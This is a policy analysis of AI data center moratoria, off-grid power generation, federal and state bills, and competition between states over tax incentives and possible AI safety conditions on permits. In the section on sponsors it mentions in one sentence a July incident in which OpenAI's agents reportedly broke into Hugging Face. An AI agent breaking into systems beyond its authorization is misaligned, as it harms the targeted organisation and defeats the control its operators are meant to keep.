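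The bill would also make the Energy Secretary publish quarterly reports on each AI data center. The reports would cover eleven subjects, including financing, water, emissions, noise and wages, but not the models trained there or who was training them. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

The last part of the bill would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for AI work at scale, to any country without laws comparable to the three items above. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, gives global coordination on AI safety as the purpose. The ban would also partly answer the objection that an American pause helps competitors, since it would deny them American chips, though China could still use chips it made itself. Probably no country has laws that match the whole list, so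 at first the ban would apply to allies as well as to China.

### Sponsors and prospects

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24, 2026, with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the Senate version, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) found in July that it had gained little support, partly because members of both parties worried about falling behind China.

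The November elections improved the bill's chances. Democrats won both chambers and will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027 (American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026). On November 17, a group of House Democrats and members-elect gathered outside the Capitol to call for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, also supports a moratorium (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). He would normally become the committee's chairman in January.

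A national moratorium on data center construction has some Republican support. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who is investigating OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, urged his party to pass one before it loses the majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists several possible allies, but most of them have focused on what data centers cost electricity customers and have not endorsed a national moratorium.

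Even with the new majorities, the bill is unlikely to become law soon. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the sponsors would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and then two-thirds of both chambers to override a likely veto from President Trump, whose administration promotes data centers.

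A milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, failed in September. It would have directed state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House 417–3 but stalled in the Senate on a 57–43 vote. Many of the Democrats who blocked it wanted something stronger, and Edwards quotes their leader, Chuck Schumer, calling it "toothless." Congress is therefore more likely to agree on electricity costs than on a halt.

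Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, is encouraging Democrats to pursue narrower measures. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* describes three bills the group has proposed for 2027, which address electricity costs, public subsidies and water rather than AI models.

### New York, Maine and other states

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill to halt state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for one year. The bill would also create new electric and water rate classes and set renewable energy targets, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports that developers would also have to fund benefits for host communities, pay prevailing wages and use American iron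 and steel.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on that bill. On July 14 she instead signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to impose a halt. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must hold all discretionary permit applications for data centers that can use 50 MW or more, except applications it had found complete before July 14. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

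The order doesn't affect local approvals or state approvals that officials grant without exercising discretion, such as coverage under an existing general permit for discharges. A developer that could design a campus to need only these approvals might still build during the pause.

According to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, the order lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental impact study, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The study will cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the burden on disadvantaged communities, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026). The state is also writing guidance for towns that bargain with developers. An outline of the guidance suggested that developers contribute $1 million per megawatt,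 or $1 billion for a gigawatt campus.

The same day, Hochul announced a separate office for digital safety and technology to address AI safety. Its first task is to regulate advanced AI development, which includes giving developers a way to report critical safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The office will also begin carrying out the RAISE Act, the state's 2025 law on AI transparency. None of these accounts links the two measures, so a developer's permit would not depend on what it reported to the new office.

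Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium when its legislature voted earlier in 2026 to bar permits for large data centers until November 2027. Brookings reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a particular project that had strong local support. Setting conditions on permits instead of barring them could have let that project go ahead on agreed terms.

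Other states have moved since then:

- **Texas** paused grid connections in August and air permits in September.
- **Oregon's** governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. She had already banned projects involving state land.
- **Virginia** has a proposal for a three-year halt, which a senator put forward in October.
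- **Georgia** has only a call for one. Senator Raphael Warnock visited the site of a planned OpenAI data center in August and then backed a statewide halt. Newsweek reports that he would lift it for projects that don't raise utility bills or cause pollution, and that involve no secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals.
- **New Mexico** may be next. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to sign an order on her first day pausing new large data centers until the state has safeguards, and legislators are considering an 18-month halt, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). When four Democratic legislators proposed a halt in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival."

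Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, one of those four, told KRWG that politicians who helped bring a huge Oracle and OpenAI campus to the state were now backing a moratorium in order to weaken the rules that would follow it. A legislator who supports a moratorium commits only to writing some rules before it ends, and those rules may be weak.

### How many local halts are there?

On March 25, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office reported in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that more than 100 communities had moratoria and 12 states were considering a statewide halt. On July 28, Brookings counted at least 100 localities and at least 15 states. Neither explains how it counted. The local figures are nearly the same despite being four months apart, so at least one is probably a rough minimum. Sanders' office also had an interest in a high number because it was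 promoting a national moratorium.

The number of local moratoria is probably well above 100 by now. In *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) found that in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction by August 5. In the weekly newsletter *Data Centers*, Urbano (2026) recorded eight new local moratoria in one week of September, along with Kentucky's first permanent ban, in Woodford County. That ban may be vulnerable in court if lawyers are right about permanent bans.

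Voters have also imposed restrictions directly. Edwards reports 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states in November, with voters favoring some restriction or ban in all but one. MeriTalk's article, based on preliminary results, gives 40 jurisdictions, also in ten states. Some of these measures set permanent limits, so they aren't moratoria.

The moratoria differ widely in length and scope. In Texas, Denton's city council approved a 90-day moratorium, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Memphis, where xAI built Colossus, considered a one-year moratorium but chose a shorter pause, according to the headline of BD+C's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

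Loudoun County, Virginia, has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*, a Russian summary of a trade report, describes the county's 12-month halt on new applications for data centers and electrical substations, backdated to September 15, 2026. The county board approved the halt with only one vote against, even though the county expects $1.3 billion from data centers in its 2027 budget, about 40% of its revenue.

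### The reasons officials and sponsors give

The table compares six halts, some in force and some only proposed. It omits Maine because Brookings and Straight Arrow's *New York becomes first state to hit pause* explain why Mills vetoed the state's bill but not why legislators wanted it. Aurora, a Denver suburb, paused new data centers across much of the city on November 23, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

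| Halt | Electricity bills or the grid | Water | Noise | Air, climate or habitat | Farmland or land use | AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill (proposed) | Yes | Reports only | Reports only | Yes | Local approval of sites | **Yes** |
| New York's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New Mexico (proposed) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Warnock's plan for Georgia (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
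| Denton | Yes | Not separately | No | Yes | No | No |
| Aurora | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, near homes | No |

Only one of the six moratoria mentions AI safety, and it is not in force. Counting Texas's pause would make it one of seven, since the governor's audit did not ask about AI models. None of the six cites the loss of farmland, although farmland has been an issue in individual rezoning fights, such as the one in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Six is a small sample of the more than 100 moratoria, and some towns may well have cited AI in resolutions that drew no wider coverage.

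Official reasons may also understate how much AI matters to the people who want these halts. The CBS exit poll in November found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters opposed having a data center in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Brookings found that some opponents fear losing jobs to AI or dislike the power of large technology companies, though environmental effects and costs were more common worries. The polls can't show which opinion came first, since someone angry about an electricity bill may come to dislike AI.

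Local officials also have a legal reason not to cite the dangers of AI in a moratorium resolution. A city council clearly has power over noise and water mains, but its power over model training is doubtful, so citing those dangers would give a developer another argument in court.

### What the halts did to projects

Lacalle gives the only national total, claiming that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of data center projects in the first half of 2026, but he doesn't say who counted them. The total may be roughly right, but it is weak evidence of what moratoria do, because it covers opposition of every kind, so a lost zoning vote would count too, and it combines canceled projects with delayed ones. He compares it with planned AI spending of $690 billion to $725 billion for the year, but the two aren't directly comparable because a project's announced value usually covers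 several years of construction.

In Aurora, Vantage Data Centers abandoned Trident, a 500 MW project that would have been the largest announced in Colorado. The mayor announced this on the evening the council voted for the moratorium, so the moratorium itself can't have stopped the project. The council had rejected a six-month pause in August and an indefinite one in October, and residents had kept up their opposition throughout.

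Two other withdrawals followed the same pattern. In September, developers withdrew a project in Prosper, Texas, hours before the town council was due to discuss it, CBS News reports. Amazon dropped a large data center in Loudoun County in late October because county officials opposed it, according to ServerNews. In all three places, the threat of refusal seems to have mattered more than a formal halt. None of these reports describes a developer moving the same project to another state.

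Some developers have applied before a moratorium took effect. Microsoft, for example, applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet in Aurora hours before the city's moratorium began. When a council debates a moratorium for months, developers have time to file, and applications already on file are often exempt. Loudoun County's backdating partly addresses this. Aurora's moratorium may also be legally weak because the city adopted it by resolution. Legal 500 notes that many courts won't let a resolution suspend a process that an ordinance created, though the answer depends on state law.

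The delay a moratorium causes is harder to measure. Loudoun's halt will delay new applicants by at least a year, and the county will need several more months after September 2027 to work through the backlog. In New York, data centers had requested nearly 12 GW of grid connections by May 2026, but many of those projects might never have gone ahead, and some may not need a discretionary state permit.

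Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that the November votes would make it harder to build data centers, while Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said that local measures would mostly leave existing projects alone, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, a summary of a Guardian report. Both have an interest in the issue, but both could be right, because new data centers could become harder to build while existing projects continue.

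New Mexico will be an early test involving a frontier developer. Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus there, covers 1,400 acres near the Mexican border and helped make data centers a state election issue. But Haaland has pledged to pause new projects, so the campus that prompted much of the anger may be allowed to continue.

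## Can a campus avoid grid regulators by generating its own power?

Texas's 2026 grid pause did not cover campuses that supply all their own power. A developer could therefore try to avoid a grid regulator, and any safety condition the regulator imposed, by building a power plant next to its computers. This is called behind-the-meter generation, because the power never passes through the utility's meter. How much regulation the developer avoids depends on whether the campus also connects to the grid, and when:

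- **On-site generation with a grid connection:** The campus makes some of its own power and draws the rest from the grid, as at Abilene. The utility, the grid operator and their regulators keep almost all their authority. In PJM, FERC has even limited how far such a campus can cut its transmission charges.
- **Bridge power:** The campus runs on its own generators until a grid connection is ready, then usually keeps them as backup. Grid regulators have little say during the first period and regain it when the campus asks to connect.
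- **Fully off-grid:** The campus has no grid connection, even for emergencies. FERC and the regional grid operator usually have no role, and the state utility commission's role depends on state law.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a campus plans to stay off the grid or to generate its own power only until it can connect. In Bowling Green, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building Meta a 350 MW gas plant that is isolated from the grid. Thomas notes in *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by Cleanview, that the site is a few hundred feet from a large substation and that Meta has offered to pay for new transmission lines, so the plant is probably a bridge to a grid connection.

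### Why an off-grid campus escapes most utility law

An off-grid campus that generates its own power uses no interstate transmission and makes no wholesale sales, so FERC generally has no authority over it. If a separate company owns the generators, its sales to the campus are retail sales, which only states regulate. The mandatory reliability standards don't apply either, because an isolated campus doesn't use the bulk power system.

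A power plant that supplies computers in another state may be an exception. The Federal Power Act treats electricity as interstate if it crosses a state line before someone uses it, so FERC could claim some authority over a line like the one from xAI's Mississippi turbines to Tennessee. But FERC would have little to regulate if the company didn't sell the power.

Under state law, it matters who owns the generators, because many states define a public utility broadly enough to include a company that sells power to others. A developer that wants a specialist company to own and run the plant may need an exemption, and several states have created such exemptions since 2025.

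Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025), which took effect in August 2025, a supplier with no connection to the existing grid is not a public utility and is exempt from the state's utility code. It loses the exemption if it connects to the grid, even for backup, or if its system crosses a state line or a public road. A large campus with a town road running through it might therefore not qualify. Exempt suppliers must still comply with the state's energy siting law. The energy consultant Konidena, in *Can New Hampshire's HB 672 serve as a model for other states*, doubts that the law will have much effect, because the exemption ends as soon as the supplier connects. He also writes that most suppliers and customers want the grid as backup, according to Utility Dive.

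West Virginia offers developers a useful exemption. Hogan Lovells' *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers* explains that customers there generally have to buy power from a regulated utility. A 2025 state law lets data centers buy it instead from a private generator inside a certified "microgrid district" of up to 2,250 acres. The state commission has no authority over the generator's rates, conditions of service or siting, according to the State of West Virginia's *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program*. Data centers must use more than 70% of the power, and no more than 10% may go to the wholesale market.

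The district still needs approval from West Virginia's Commerce Secretary, an economic development official who takes the place of a utility regulator. The developer applies with a confidential letter that describes its intended customers, finances and generators. The Secretary does not have to follow rate law, but has little reason to ask about AI models.

Utah's 2025 law covers a "closed private generation system" that serves at least 100 MW of demand without connecting to any utility. Utah Legislature's *Electric Utility Amendments* (2025), the March 2025 text, lets the customer negotiate directly with a private supplier without first asking the local utility for service. The supplier must register with the state commission and meet any reliability standards the commission sets. The final version, Utah Legislature's *S.B. 132* (2025), kept the framework for closed systems.

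Two other states changed their approval rules but did not free private generators from utility law as completely. Thomas reports that Ohio's House Bill 15 created a 45-day approval for behind-the-meter plants without public notice, a hearing or required consultation with local officials. New Mexico let microgrid operators bypass its renewable energy requirements. Minnesota's regulators instead treated large backup generators like other power plants even though they had no grid connection, according to Gibson Dunn's *When Data Center Developers Have Options*. Supporters of data centers quickly proposed a bill to reverse that.

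### The federal bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the DATA Act in January 2026. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (2026), would create a type of supplier called a consumer-regulated electric utility, which could serve only new loads. Neither the supplier nor its customers could connect to the grid. Representative Nick Begich of Alaska sponsored the House version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026). Both bills will lapse when Congress adjourns in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

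Most of the exemptions would confirm what is already true of an isolated campus. The bill would go further in three places:

1. It has no rule against crossing state lines, so it would probably remove any authority FERC has over a plant in one state that serves computers in another.
2. It would exempt these suppliers from the whole Federal Power Act, including section 202(c), which the Energy Secretary could otherwise use to order a temporary connection to an isolated plant in an emergency.
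3. When a supplier wanted to build along an existing public right-of-way, officials could consider only how it would restore the land and respond to storms. They could not attach a condition about AI to that approval.

The bill does not expressly exempt suppliers from state utility law, so a developer in a state without its own exemption might gain little from it. Utility Dive reports that environmental, zoning and permitting rules would also still apply. The exemption would end as soon as the campus connected to the grid, so a developer using its own generators while waiting for a connection would benefit only until then.

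### How much on-site power is planned, and how much exists?

In mid-2026, Cleanview identified 59 data centers that together planned to build about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. The February edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* had counted 46 sites and 56 GW.

Only about 2 GW was operating, including 1,498 MW from xAI's turbines and 360 MW from Abilene's. Abilene also draws on the grid. Another 1.1 GW was under construction, 36% of the total had permits, and the remaining 60% was still being planned. Thomas expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027.

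OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases that rely on more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power, according to Thomas. The largest projects include:

| Project | Planned on-site power | Customer | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2.58 GW of gas engines | Oracle and OpenAI | Data center buildings going up; no generators visible from satellite |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | Oracle and OpenAI | Unlikely to be fully running in 2027 |
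| Monarch, West Virginia | 2 GW of gas engines in the first phase; fully off-grid | Microsoft and Nscale, for 1.35 GW | Deliveries due from September 2026 |
| Joule, Utah | 4 GW of gas engines ordered; fully off-grid | None signed | First 455 MW due by late 2026 |

Other counts are higher because they define the category differently. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 189 GW of US gas capacity intended to power data centers directly, including dedicated plants that aren't behind the meter. About 16.9 GW was under construction. More than half of the projects had not named a turbine or engine manufacturer, which suggests that many are far from ready. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 114 GW of on-site gas planned at data centers worldwide, nearly 90% of it in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers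 Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

Much of this planned capacity will never be built. Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas projects have reached operation, and Thomas expects 20% to 25% of the current ones to do so, as he told Axios for *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Applying his range to Cleanview's 90 GW gives 18 GW to 22 GW. The energy data company Enverus used a different method and reached a similar figure, forecasting that on-site power would serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the capacity added, according to Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*. On that forecast, nearly two-thirds of new capacity would still depend mainly on the grid. Campuses with no grid connection would make up only part of the rest, because many sites with their own generators will also have a connection.

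### Running 500 MW without the grid

An off-grid campus has to build its own reserves rather than share those of hundreds of power plants, and the generators are hard to get. The largest and most efficient gas turbines may not arrive until the early 2030s. Orders for gas turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Developers are buying smaller machines instead, which Haubert says can be running in 18 to 24 months, compared with up to 80 months for a large plant. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Fuel cell production is also limited. Bloom Energy, which makes Project Jupiter's fuel cells, was producing 1 GW a year when the project ordered up to 2.45 GW.

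The campus also needs spare generators. Suppose it uses a constant 500 MW, including cooling. Each generator is out of service 5% of the time for repairs or maintenance, and one outage doesn't make another more likely. The campus buys 50 MW turbines, so ten must be running:

1. With exactly ten turbines, all of them are available only 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). The campus falls short of full power for about 3,500 hours a year.
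2. One spare, a standard the industry calls N+1, reduces this to about 890 hours, or 37 days.
3. A second spare reduces it to about 170 hours.
4. A third reduces it to about 27 hours. The campus now has 650 MW of turbines to supply 500 MW.

Smaller machines need less spare capacity, because the loss of one matters less.

| Generator size | Running at full power | Installed | Total capacity | Hours a year below full power |
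|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 2 | 3 | 750 MW (1.5 times demand) | About 64 |
| 50 MW | 10 | 13 | 650 MW (1.3 times demand) | About 27 |
| 2 MW | 250 | 275 | 550 MW (1.1 times demand) | About 14 |

The first and last rows match the ratios Haubert gives, roughly 1.5 for large plants and as low as 1.1 for engines and fuel cells. A training campus could manage with fewer spare generators than one that answers users' questions, because the developer can save a training run's progress and resume after an interruption, or run some chips more slowly while a turbine is under repair. Frontier training is therefore among the computing work best suited to off-grid power.

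Spare generators don't handle the sudden swings in demand during training, which Thomas says are faster than any gas generator can follow. Many of these projects therefore add large batteries. Meta's 350 MW gas plant at Bowling Green will have 339 MW of batteries.

The assumption that generators fail independently doesn't hold if the gas stops, because they all burn fuel from the same pipe. Turbines that use 9 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour would need about 100 million cubic feet a day to supply 500 MW. A site without a large pipeline nearby needs a new one, which a regulator can refuse. New Mexico blocked a planned pipeline that would have supplied Project Jupiter, according to Thomas. The project later switched from turbines to fuel cells, but it still needs gas.

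FERC could still be involved if the campus needs a new interstate gas pipeline, because the Natural Gas Act requires FERC to approve such pipelines and lets it attach conditions. Those conditions would bind the pipeline company, not the campus. *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* also covers the Natural Gas Act, so FERC would have as much trouble justifying a condition on AI models in a pipeline approval as in an electricity tariff.

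### Is it too expensive?

Martos uses a construction cost of $1,375 per kilowatt for simple gas turbine plants. At that price the 13 turbines in the example would cost about $890 million. If the owner recovers 15% of this each year, the capital cost is about $31 per megawatt-hour. Gas at $4 per million Btu adds $36, and staff and maintenance might plausibly add $10. The total of about $77 is close to the average of roughly $80 that US industrial customers paid in 2024.

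The real cost is probably higher, since the estimate omits batteries, a new pipeline and the supplier's profit, and Martos says developers are paying "top dollar" for turbines. However, a fully off-grid campus in PJM would not pay for the region's generating capacity. Abreu reports in *Powering AI* that the price of capacity is capped at about $333 per megawatt-day, which is about $14 per megawatt-hour for a campus that uses power at a constant rate.

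If on-site power costs $50 per megawatt-hour more than grid power, a 500 MW campus would pay an extra $220 million a year. By Cleanview's estimate of AI data center revenue, the same campus could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year, so the revenue from opening one year earlier could cover more than two decades of the extra power cost. Some of that revenue would go to other expenses, and a campus used only for training earns nothing directly. Even so, a developer that can get the turbines and the gas is unlikely to stay on the grid just because its power is cheaper.

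### Approvals an off-grid developer still needs

A fully off-grid campus avoids the utility service agreement, the grid study and, in some states, the utility commission. It still needs the following:

- **Air permits:** These become harder to get, because the campus burns all its own fuel. At the emission rates alleged in the xAI lawsuit, with catalysts removing 90% of the nitrogen oxides, a gas plant running all year would cross the 250-ton threshold for a major permit at about 730 MW. In Vineland, New Jersey, Microsoft's supplier Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant, on which seven of nine planned deliveries of computing depend.
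- **Land use approval:** Noisy generators give neighbors another reason to object. Some states also review large power plants. Meta's supplier in New Albany, Ohio, needed a certificate from the state's power siting board as well as an air permit, according to MMCG. Developers can sometimes avoid a state review, as in Wyoming, where Thomas says some build in existing industrial parks to escape an 18-month process.
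- **Gas supply:** The campus needs a contract for fuel and often a new pipeline, which has its own approvals.
- **Water and construction permits:** A plant that uses steam may need cooling water, which a grid-connected campus would leave to power stations elsewhere. Large building sites also need stormwater permits, as SpaceXAI found in Mississippi.

The agencies that grant these approvals have the least authority over AI. A developer that leaves the grid also avoids the power-shedding condition, the only one of the five test conditions that FERC and state commissions could probably impose. Officials can't shut down a campus with no grid connection by opening a utility breaker, so a state would need a law covering the generators or the gas supply.

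### Would safety conditions push campuses off the grid?

Thomas attributes the move to on-site power mainly to the wait for grid connections, which can reach seven years in northern Virginia. He also thinks Texas's Senate Bill 6 may have encouraged it, and AEP Ohio's minimum payments partly explain the projects in Ohio. If rules about cost and curtailment can encourage campuses to generate their own power, rules about AI could too.

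Whether developers would leave the grid to avoid a condition depends on what the condition would cost them. In the 500 MW example, leaving the grid costs $220 million a year. A requirement to report who will train what would cost far less, so it would give almost no developer a reason to leave. Strong security for model weights costs more, but a company with valuable models would need much of it anyway. If regulators required approval before a large training run, a single month of delay could cost the developer more than $400 million in revenue. Developers would probably leave the grid to avoid that condition if they could get generators. Those already planning their own plants could leave most easily, and they include the developers of some of the largest campuses.

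Bridge power, which a campus generates for itself until it joins the grid, weakens the conditions regulators can attach to a grid connection. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run on 813 small gas generators, isolated from the grid, for its first five years. Thomas expects the local utility to seek approval to connect them after that. Denying a connection to a finished campus that sits idle without one could cost its developer billions of dollars. But by the time El Paso's regulators consider the request, the campus will have its own working power supply, so they could withhold only backup and perhaps cheaper electricity.

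State lawmakers could set a safety condition in advance, because they grant the exemptions for private generators. West Virginia already requires a developer to describe its customers and obtain a certificate before using the exemption. The legislature could also require the developer to report planned training runs, without having to show that the reports related to electric service.

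## Does competition between states weaken the conditions?

If Ohio required outside testing of the models trained at a campus and Indiana didn't, a developer with a free choice would build in Indiana, and Ohio would lose the construction jobs and tax revenue. Other states would notice and leave testing out of their own laws. Economists call this a race to the bottom. xAI did something similar over a short distance when it put turbines in Mississippi to power computers in Tennessee.

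The argument that competition weakens conditions is stronger for AI safety than for noise or water. If a noisy campus moves from Ohio to Indiana, Ohio at least gets rid of the noise. If a campus moves to avoid model testing, Ohio loses the taxes and is still exposed to whatever the model can do, because a cyberattack can come from any state. Most of the benefit of a safety condition also goes to people elsewhere, while the host state bears the whole cost of driving the project away. Even a governor who took the danger seriously might decide that the condition wasn't worth losing the project.

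But to move, the developer needs an equally good site in another state. Some grid connections in northern Virginia take up to seven years, so a state with spare power can ask for more than its neighbors without losing the project. A gigawatt campus also needs hundreds of acres, heavy power lines or a large gas pipeline, and a local government that will allow it, and few places have all of these.

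Developers also care more about speed than about cost. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $45,000 per chip, a 7% sales tax would be $3,150, about as much as it costs to leave the chip idle for three and a half months. A state that connects a campus four months sooner than its rivals could charge the full tax and still be the cheaper place to build.

Competition also depends on officials wanting the project. A Pew Research Center survey in the summer of 2026 found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area (Gibbs, 2026, *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*). A governor may therefore not lose any votes if a campus goes to a neighboring state.

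### What states give up to attract data centers

States have competed most openly through tax breaks. The most common one exempts servers and other equipment from sales tax, which helps data centers more than most businesses because data centers replace their chips every few years. At least 38 states offer some kind of incentive (Leddy 2026, *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*). Data Center Frontier's *Incentivizing the Digital Future* counted 42 in August 2025 by including states that have no sales tax.

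States were still making their terms more generous in 2025. Michigan extended its exemption to 2050, or to 2065 for previously developed land. Kansas created a 20-year exemption for operators investing at least $250 million. When West Virginia made it easier for data centers to buy power from private generators, Governor Patrick Morrisey said the new laws would make it the country's most attractive state for data centers, Pluribus News reports.

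These breaks have cost far more than lawmakers expected:

- **Virginia** gave up $4.5 billion in tax from fiscal year 2021 through 2025, according to Heckt, in *JLARC*, an account of a review by the state legislature's auditor. In 2008 lawmakers had heard that the exemption would cost at most $1.54 million a year, a state senator said in Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*.
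- **Ohio** gave up $1.6 billion in 2025 alone, against an original estimate of $136 million, according to WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (2026).
- **Indiana** has forgone $825 million since 2019, and about $611 million of that went to Amazon in two years, according to Smith and Bonilla Muñiz (2026), in *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks*.

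National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) disputes that sales tax exemptions for data center equipment are subsidies. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, for good reason, and that data centers get the same treatment. That is a fair point about tax policy, but it makes little difference to the competition between states, because a state that taxes servers is a more expensive place to build than neighbors that don't.

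### Do the tax breaks decide where developers build?

People in the business say tax breaks influence where data centers are built. Andy Cvengros of the real estate firm JLL told Fortune (2025) that a state without incentives is "often a nonstarter" for the largest technology companies. Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026) also calls the breaks a key factor in where large operators build. Indiana's official report, published December 1, 2026, argues that much of the investment would not have come to the state without the breaks. JLL earns money from data center deals, and the state's economic development agency helped write Indiana's report, so both have some reason to emphasize the incentives.

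State evaluators now credit tax breaks with much less construction than they used to. They estimate the "but for" share, meaning the share of construction that would not have happened without the tax break. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) used to assume 90% to 100%, but in November 2026 it lowered this to about 50% after a statistical analysis of exemptions across the country. A State of Georgia evaluation estimated 30%, where a 2022 study had assumed 90%. Georgia's estimate implies that 70% of the forgiven tax goes to construction that would have happened anyway. The evaluation also warns that no model can control for everything that affects a business decision.

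These estimates suggest that a cost of around 5% to 7% on equipment can drive away 30% or 50% of the data center construction a state would otherwise get. A safety condition that cost as much might do the same, but most would probably cost less. The estimates also cover data centers of every kind, some of which can locate almost anywhere, whereas a frontier training campus needs an unusual amount of power in one place. JLARC expects tax breaks to matter less from now on, because power, other infrastructure and community acceptance are becoming bigger concerns for developers.

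### Did projects leave when states asked for more?

In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with data center tax incentives considered cutting them back, according to a Bloomberg Tax count reported in Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Most of the bills failed. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, found that only eight states passed legislation to repeal or restrict the breaks, and that Maine was the only one to repeal all of them. Governors acted on their own in Ohio, Illinois, Massachusetts and Nebraska.

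The table gives examples from Leddy; Priest (2026), *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, on Arizona; slides by Albertine and Held on Oregon; and Smart Industry's *As AI adoption matures, data center controversies move to the fore*, on Virginia.

| State | What changed in 2026 | What developers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Ended incentives for data centers that open on or after August 1 | Incentives for data centers already open |
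| Ohio | Stopped considering new applications for the sales tax exemption | Exemptions already approved |
| Arizona | Froze its sales tax exemption through 2029 | The right to build; the governor opposed a moratorium |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for refurbished urban data centers | The exemption for new ones |
| Oregon | Closed one property tax abatement to data centers for a year | Two other abatements of up to 15 years |
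| Virginia | Added a tax on data centers' electricity use | The sales tax exemption |

The industry predicted that developers would leave. *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that when Virginia's senate voted to end the exemption, the Data Center Coalition said the tax would "effectively halt investment." Amazon bought land in northern Virginia for another data center the same month. The purchase is weak evidence against the warning, because the senate's plan had not become law and never did. The final budget kept the exemption and added the electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to a cap. A campus that used 500 MW around the clock would owe about $48 million a year before the cap, less than 1% of what Cleanview estimates it could earn.

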